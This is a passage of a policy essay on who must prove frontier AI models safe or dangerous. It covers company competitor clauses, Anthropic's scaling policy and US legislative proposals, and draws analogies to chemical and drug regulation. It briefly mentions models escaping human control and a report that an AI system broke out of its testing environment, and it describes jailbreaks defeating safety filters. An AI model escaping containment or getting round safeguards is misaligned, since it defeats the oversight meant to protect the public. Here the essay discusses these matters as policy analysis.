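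Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If Meta and a rival each had a model that could take an attacker all the way to a weapon, neither model would reach the threshold, because the attack could happen with the other one. Both models could go on sale, although the attack would be impossible if neither did.

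Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the illness. A developer that recognized a risk, put in a safeguard and then removed it because of a competitor might be in an especially weak position, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

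### When matching a rival adds risk

The clauses depend on total risk staying about the same when one more company lowers its safeguards. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this holds only if attackers know about the rival's less safeguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

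Suppose 100 people look for help with a weapon. Forty know about the rival's unguarded model and use it. The other 60 try the company's better-known product, get refusals and give up. If the company removes its filter to match the rival, the number who get help rises from 40 to 100, although the company's model is no worse than the rival's. In the formula above, *s* is the same for both models, but the release changes *n*.

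The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using chatbots like it, whoever makes them. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

A company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't discover all of them by using the product. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. The claim that differences are easy to measure is therefore probably true of two models that the same laboratory can test side by side, but much less true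 of two companies' safeguards.

### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached certain levels of dangerous ability. It mentioned competitors only in connection with an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

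The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic's own staff. But its competitor clause was broader. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, Anthropic might lower its own measures, because its contribution to the extra risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

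Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. This overstates the old commitment, because the 2024 clause allowed an exception, but the exception was narrow and the policy otherwise set an absolute standard.

By early 2026 the rule was becoming hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reported on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy.

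### Version 3

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was what it called a zone of ambiguity. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and Washington was more interested in competitiveness. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. The research organization RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

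Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. It also credited the old rules with leading it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and said it had put the stronger protections in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. So the best evidence that a company can keep an absolute promise on its own comes from Anthropic, but it concerns a lower level of danger than the one Anthropic was now worried about.

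The main argument in the new policy is about collective action. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably include a strong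 case that people can't "reliably, sustainably" get around the safeguards, which would require the safeguards to stay effective over time. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. The gap is wider for models that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic plans security projects, logging, testing and reports, but it recommends that the industry make strong arguments that even teams backed by leading states could not misuse or steal the model.

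In exchange, Anthropic took on some disclosure duties. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members, must approve it too. OpenAI's clause, as Williams and colleagues reproduce it, requires a public announcement but no approval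 of this kind.

### What Anthropic promises about competitors

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has an appendix of three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their overall efforts, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort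 to catch up, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

Suppose that three companies, one of them Anthropic, are close to a highly capable model, and that one of the other two is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because not every competitor is careful. Nothing in the appendix then requires Anthropic to delay, though this is the case that the collective-action argument is about. Anthropic also doesn't have to delay if it can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often, because both commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors. It may still choose to pause and writes that it would strongly consider doing so. Version 3.1 made this freedom explicit after readers had asked about it.

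### The threshold in November 2026

In a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, shortly before it went public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the versions of the filing. The November 2 version had said that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold. Anthropic based its later determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. On November 9, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said this was uncertain.

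The policy's threshold is met if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the pace it would expect without AI's help, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to Zinner, the nonprofit evaluator METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

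The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Meeting the threshold mainly triggers a list of company plans, such as comprehensive logs of AI development and security research. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already finished one item in October, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounties combined. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to prove that the absolute risk is acceptable before it continues. Under the 2023 approach, Anthropic would have had to stop if it passed a threshold without the required safeguards.

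### Critics and defenders

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and argued that this would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He was grateful that Anthropic had admitted the change in advance. In a second post, he described the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can alter at any time, so outsiders must trust its judgment. He also thought Anthropic should at least meet its own recommendations for the industry while it is ahead of its competitors.

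Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had argued for the rewrite, defended it by saying that the specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. After reading the August 2026 edition of the company's risk report, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these disclosures, and he liked that Anthropic assessed both absolute and marginal risk. He still objected to Anthropic's habit of rewording its thresholds as its models approach them.

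In November, Anthropic's chief executive gave a broader defense in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a careful company at the front can raise its competitors' standards, because job candidates and customers reward good practices and competitors then copy them. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first, but he wants to slow down. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is absolute, but he didn't state a test for it.

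Anthropic has since held back in ways that no competitor clause required. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the postponement. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless.

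## The position that government must prove danger before it blocks a release

Anthropic could postpone training its next model without proving anything. On this view, a government that wanted to force such a delay on a company would first have to prove that the model was dangerous. Until the government does, the company with the biology filter may release its model and keep selling it.

### Why the government

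Supporters of this position want new technology to be treated the same way as publishing a book or opening a machine shop. A person can do either without first showing that nobody will come to harm, and anyone who wants to stop them needs a reason that a court will accept. The policy writer Adam Thierer calls this rule for new technology "permissionless innovation".

They also argue that nobody can finish proving a product safe, because an objector can always describe another way for it to go wrong. Suppose an agency makes the developer of a safe model rule out 20 possible catastrophes. If each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, and the tests are independent, the model has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing them all. Each new worry lowers that chance, and raising one takes the objector no effort. In a draft executive order of November 2025, the Trump administration made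 the related complaint that California's AI safety laws were based on "purely speculative suspicion", according to Common Dreams' *Executive Order Attacking State AI Laws*.

Officials can also use a veto for purposes that have nothing to do with safety. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to get the Energy Department's approval before deploying advanced models. Dean Ball, then at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). An official with such a veto could trade approvals for favors or punish a company that had annoyed the president.

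Supporters can point to the administration's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026. After the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the administration declared it a "supply chain risk" and tried to bar federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it. Raul, who had signed a court brief on Anthropic's side, argued in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) that this violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. The dispute was about what the government buys, so it is only indirect evidence about safety reviews, but it suggests how the same officials might use a veto over releases.

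The proposed remedy is to make officials prove their case to a judge. They would have to present evidence that the company can answer, and a judge with life tenure has less reason than they do to care whether a company has displeased the president.

The argument that worries are endless is strongest against a requirement that developers rule out every scenario. It is weaker against a limit on total risk, such as the one Wasil and colleagues proposed. The appeal to liberty is also weaker when the people who might die never agreed to the risk.

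### Forty years of chemicals

The United States applied this rule to industrial chemicals for four decades. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days ahead, but it didn't have to test the chemical first. The company could start production if the EPA did nothing in that time, which the agency could extend to 180 days. The EPA could propose an order limiting a chemical it knew too little about, but if the company objected, the order did not take effect and the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction.

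About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and companies could keep making each one unless the EPA showed that it presented an "unreasonable risk". To make a company test one of these chemicals, the EPA generally had to show first that it might present such a risk or that people were exposed to a lot of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of these chemicals and had restricted five. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. The EPA had no good way to find out which of the untested chemicals were harmless, though many probably were.

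A 1980 Supreme Court decision, known as the *Benzene* case, set out how much a regulator has to prove under a workplace safety law, not the 1976 Act. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe dose of a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk.

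Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. He said that nobody could call a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. OSHA could use cautious assumptions, as long as it estimated the risk. In 1987 it imposed the same limit again, after calculating that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

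So a regulator can meet this burden of proof, though it took OSHA nine years in the benzene case. OSHA could also study workers who had breathed benzene for decades, while officials who want to block an AI model before its release have no such record of exposure.

### The asbestos ban

In 1989, after a decade of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, whose dangers were well known by then. But the 1976 Act allowed the EPA to impose only the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the EPA's most important case under the Act.

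The EPA had compared only two possibilities, a ban and no further regulation. The judges held that it should have started with the least burdensome option, such as a warning label, estimated its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only after showing that the first was inadequate. Because a ban was the most burdensome option, the EPA could choose a ban only after rejecting all the others.

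The manufacturers had produced evidence that some asbestos substitutes might cause cancer and that brakes without asbestos might lead to more road deaths. Because of this evidence, the EPA also had to show that the substitutes would not do more harm than asbestos.

The cost also troubled the judges. The EPA estimated that the whole ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans in the same period.

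This test is comparative and puts the burden of proof on the regulator. If there were ten milder rules, the EPA had to show that all ten were inadequate, and a manufacturer could win by finding one that the EPA had not properly ruled out. Under such a test, an official who wanted to block the company's biology model would have to show that neither a better filter, nor user vetting, nor any other measure the company could propose would be enough.

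### What Congress changed in 2016

The EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under the Act until 2019, three years after Congress had rewritten it.

The 2016 reform reversed the default for new chemicals. The EPA must now make a decision on every notice, and the company can't start production until it has. The company may go ahead if the EPA finds the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If the EPA has too little information to judge, it must restrict or forbid production. By its own estimate, the EPA had made formal decisions on only about a fifth of new chemicals before the reform. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" rule, told the EPA to ignore costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and let it order tests without first finding a risk.

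The EPA has struggled with the extra work. Companies still don't have to submit a fixed set of tests, so its staff must often estimate a chemical's hazards from similar ones. In 2023 the GAO reported that since 2017 the agency had usually finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. A missed deadline used to free the company to start production, but now the company has to wait. (A later section compares the cost of such delays with the cost of harmful releases.)

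The EPA still has to find an unreasonable risk before it can restrict an existing chemical. Even so, in 2024 it issued rules for five of them, as many as in the Act's first 40 years, including a ban on the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. Manufacturers challenged several of the rules in court. The EPA had the burden of proof for existing chemicals both before and after 2016. The changes in how much it had to prove and how easily it could get the evidence seem to have mattered a great deal.

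### What American law asks of AI developers

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company therefore has to show what it did about catastrophic risk, but not that the risk is low. If it publishes nothing, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the model can stay on the market.

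*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform later policies. This avoids one weakness of the 1976 chemicals law, which gave the EPA the burden of persuasion but not the means to get the facts.

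New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, so New York will not require prior approval either. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law.

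An executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026 asks developers to submit frontier models to the federal government for a 30-day review before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan described participation as voluntary in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers who participate don't have to prove anything about their models, and those who decline may still release theirs. A month before the order, Hatheway objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

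The White House has also kept its framework for these reviews secret, so developers can't know what would count as passing. Semafor points out that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but suspects that the government does not yet have much of a method.

In September leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that misses either deadline can keep selling its models.

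### The suspension of June 2026

Despite these voluntary arrangements, the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June 2026 on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, because of a reported vulnerability. According to the think tank LawAI, the company in practice had to withdraw public access entirely. Access ended on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and the models returned the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Department did not have to prove to a judge beforehand that the models were dangerous.

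People who want the government to bear the burden of proof see the suspension as an example of what they fear. Anthropic lost its best products for nearly three weeks on the word of the executive branch, a few months after its quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic responded that the government should block a model only through a fair and transparent process.

The blogger thezvi, by contrast, thinks the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward, and that in practice it already can. He complains that the government improvised when it did so, which damaged relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable. He would prefer a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court.

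LawAI takes no position on whether the controls were wise, because that depends on how serious the vulnerability was. It calls the controls a "de facto licensing regime" and concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a law. Without a hearing, the public has no finding on whether the government stopped something dangerous or harmed a company needlessly.

### Two bills

The main bill before Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Obernolte and Trahan. Its text is dated July 22, 2026, and they introduced it the next day. Jay Obernolte's office reported in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The bill was still in committee in September and will lapse in early January unless Congress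 passes it first.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill on Capitol Hill, which Politico published on October 16. The table draws on the text of the FRONTIER Act and on two accounts of Anthropic's draft: CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
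|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
| Source of the risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; certain crimes by an unsupervised model; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
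| Decision maker | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if Commerce asks |
| Standard of proof | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing; a court may overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Commerce must persuade the judge, who decides "without deference" |
| Default | The model stays on the market unless the Secretary issues an order | The model stays on the market unless the judge issues an order |

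The standards differ more than the table may suggest. A court that asks whether an order is arbitrary checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. If the evidence about the biology model were evenly balanced, a well-explained order under the FRONTIER Act would probably survive, but Commerce would lose under Anthropic's draft, assuming the ordinary civil standard applies.

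Suppose also that the filter works for seven months, and then somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending the model the same day if the danger was too imminent to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days, and make a new finding for each renewal.

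The government would therefore have to keep proving that the model was dangerous, while the company would never have to prove that its filter would last. The bill does require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor, who must report within seven days if an earlier finding of adequate protection no longer holds. That report would help the Secretary notice the jailbreak.

Both bills would let the government block a model whose safeguard has already failed. But if expert testers predicted on release day that somebody would defeat the filter within the year, the government probably could not act under either bill, because a danger that may be months away is hardly imminent. For anyone whose main concern is durability, this is the most serious weakness of both proposals.

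The FRONTIER Act also leaves gaps in the company's protection. The Secretary has to support the order with evidence at the hearing but also decides the outcome, and no court may review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A model could be off the market for 45 days without a judge looking at the evidence, more than twice as long as in June. However, the company would see the information behind the order, and the order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

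The FRONTIER Act also doesn't count information toward catastrophic risk if anyone could already find it, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore probably couldn't defend its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 lists several ways to give an agency power over unsafe models (Anthropic, 2026). In one of them, the agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if an outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. A developer that did not publish the reports could therefore lose the right to deploy further models, a stricter default than in either bill. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. The framework also suggests that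 the agency might have to sue for any remedy, perhaps with temporary restrictions that would end if a court did not uphold them.

Under the October draft, blocking a model would require a lawsuit, and the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. According to Calvin, whose comments thezvi reproduces, Commerce would also have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. This requirement is similar to the one that defeated the asbestos ban.

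Outside evaluators would inspect the models and would have to report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But they would need no license, and the companies would choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim adds that Commerce would still have to make its own case to the judge, separate from any evaluator's findings.

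The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states are already suing OpenAI and have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law.

Bullock was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also gave the best argument for its weak shutdown power: a president who dislikes a particular AI company could easily abuse a stronger power. Even someone who takes the risks seriously might want to limit the power for that reason.

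Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the draft with existing powers to deal with urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He wrote that the thresholds came from California law and that the draft had improved on the June framework by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model. He promised clearer wording on state law. thezvi answered that the comparison fails because ordinary workplace and chemical accidents are not permanent catastrophes, and that even under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the employer first.

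The history of chemicals regulation partly supports the critics. An agency would probably use its power rarely if it had to sue, show that nothing milder would work, and justify the costs. But unlike the 1976 Act, Anthropic's draft requires testing and outside evaluation, so Commerce would have more evidence to present. It would also be overseeing a handful of companies rather than thousands.

Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. But CNA reports that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right about export controls, a future administration could avoid the judge by repeating what the government did in June. The FRONTIER Act would more explicitly make its procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model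 because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still get around this by giving another reason for the restriction.

### Amodei's proposals of November 30

Six weeks later Dario Amodei asked for considerably more than his company's draft did. He had already argued in June that the White House order should make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would then test the model, and regulators could block its release, training or internal use if they considered the risk unacceptable.

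Amodei's third principle was that independent evaluators should work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The fourth was the waiting period of 60 to 90 days described in the previous section. The fifth was that the law should block any model that crosses certain thresholds of ability without a matching improvement in safety and security.

The last of these moves furthest from the position in this section. Once a model had crossed a threshold, it would stay off the market until somebody showed that its safeguards had improved enough. The government would not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Much would depend on who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had difficulty deciding this about Claude Opus 4, which suggests that the argument over the burden of proof would start with that decision.

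Two other parts of the essay are responses to complaints about the October draft. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed every rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei also welcomed the Accord but argued that voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that breaks its word could endanger the public.

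Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. His comments appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Other critics thought the proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under such a ban, the government would have to prove how powerful a model is, and the quality of its safeguards might not matter.

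## The position that approval should be provisional and the proof continue

Nobody can observe a year of a filter's performance before releasing it. Some people conclude that a regulator should approve a company's biology model on early evidence, keep the burden of proof on the company, and let the approval lapse if later evidence is missing or bad.

### Why some of the proof has to wait

Laboratory tests can't reproduce what thousands of strangers will try after release, and keeping the model in the laboratory for a year wouldn't help, because the strangers still couldn't use it. If a company must prove a year's performance before release, it can offer only forecasts. Under a provisional approval, the company must withdraw its product unless it keeps producing evidence that the safeguard works.

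The regulator can also accept weaker evidence at the start, provided it can correct a mistake quickly. Suppose the company submits new evidence every τ months and the regulator needs *d* months to act on a bad result. If the filter fails at a random moment and nobody notices until the next submission, the failed filter stays in use for an average of

$$\frac{\tau}{2} + d$$

months. With a report every six months and a regulator that acts within one month, that is four months. Reporting every three months would cut it to two and a half. But if *d* is four years, the reporting interval hardly matters.

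### Drugs approved on a stand-in measure

The FDA has approved some drugs provisionally since 1992. Under "accelerated approval", the maker of a drug for a serious disease can win approval by showing that the drug improves a stand-in measure, such as how often tumors shrink. The FDA must consider the measure reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or better. The maker still needs substantial evidence, the standard that Congress set in 1962, but only of the drug's effect on the stand-in. It must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients do live longer or better. The FDA grants regular approval if the trial succeeds, and may withdraw approval if the trial fails or the maker doesn't pursue it diligently.

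Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for particular uses, granted between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal a median of 3.8 years. The accelerated procedure gave patients important drugs about three years earlier than the ordinary one would have.

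Conversion to regular approval didn't always mean that patients lived longer. Only a third of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant improvement in survival. Drugs whose trials showed this improvement received regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Companies seem to report good results sooner, which is a reason to treat missing evidence as a bad sign.

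Many confirmatory trials run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that the FDA's drug center had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

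The delays have persisted. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 of them past their deadline. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval are behind schedule or overdue.

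Withdrawal is slow too. For 23 cancer approvals that rested on trials without a control group, the average time from approval to withdrawal was five years, and the longest was just over ten. The FDA approved one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca in June 2020. It withdrew that approval on September 30, 2026, after a confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival, as Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*.

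### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a hormone injection to prevent premature birth. Its trial of 463 women was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier. It used a stand-in measure, the share of women who gave birth before 37 weeks, which was 37% with the drug and 55% with a placebo. The FDA would have expected about 37% in the placebo group, so the drug may have looked good because that group did unusually badly. The FDA declined to approve Makena in its first two reviews, but approved it in 2011 after new research showed that babies born only a few weeks early also face higher risks.

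The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women and found no effect on the babies' health or on early births.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena | |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the confirmatory trial has failed | 8 years, 1 month |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal | 1 year, 7 months |
| October 2022 | The FDA holds a hearing | 2 years |
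| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena | 6 months |

The trial took nearly a decade, partly because American women had little reason to join when they might get a placebo and could get Makena from their doctors instead. The FDA's drug center argued that nobody could run another such trial in the United States while the drug was on sale. Provisional approval can therefore hinder the trial meant to confirm it.

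At the hearing, the drug center relied on two grounds, either of which was enough. The confirmatory trial had failed to verify the benefit, and the evidence as a whole no longer showed that the drug worked. Neither required proof that Makena didn't work. Covis, which owned the drug by then, conceded the first. In *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, Witten (2023) records an advisory committee member saying that no study can ever prove a drug has no effect, and that they were back where they had been before anyone studied it. Another member abstained on the second ground because nobody had shown that Makena didn't work, which in effect put the burden of proof on the FDA. Thirteen of the 15 voting members disagreed with her, and 14 voted against leaving the drug on the market during a new trial.

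So the company still had to prove the benefit, and it lost. But the FDA had to begin the withdrawal and see it through, and Makena stayed on sale while it did so. The law also says only that the FDA "may" withdraw a drug when there are grounds to, so Covis could argue against withdrawal even if grounds existed. It proposed keeping Makena for high-risk women, based on results from 87 of the 1,708 participants. It also warned that if Makena were withdrawn, pharmacies would mix their own versions and Black women, who have more premature births, would be left without a treatment. Witten rejected each of these arguments.

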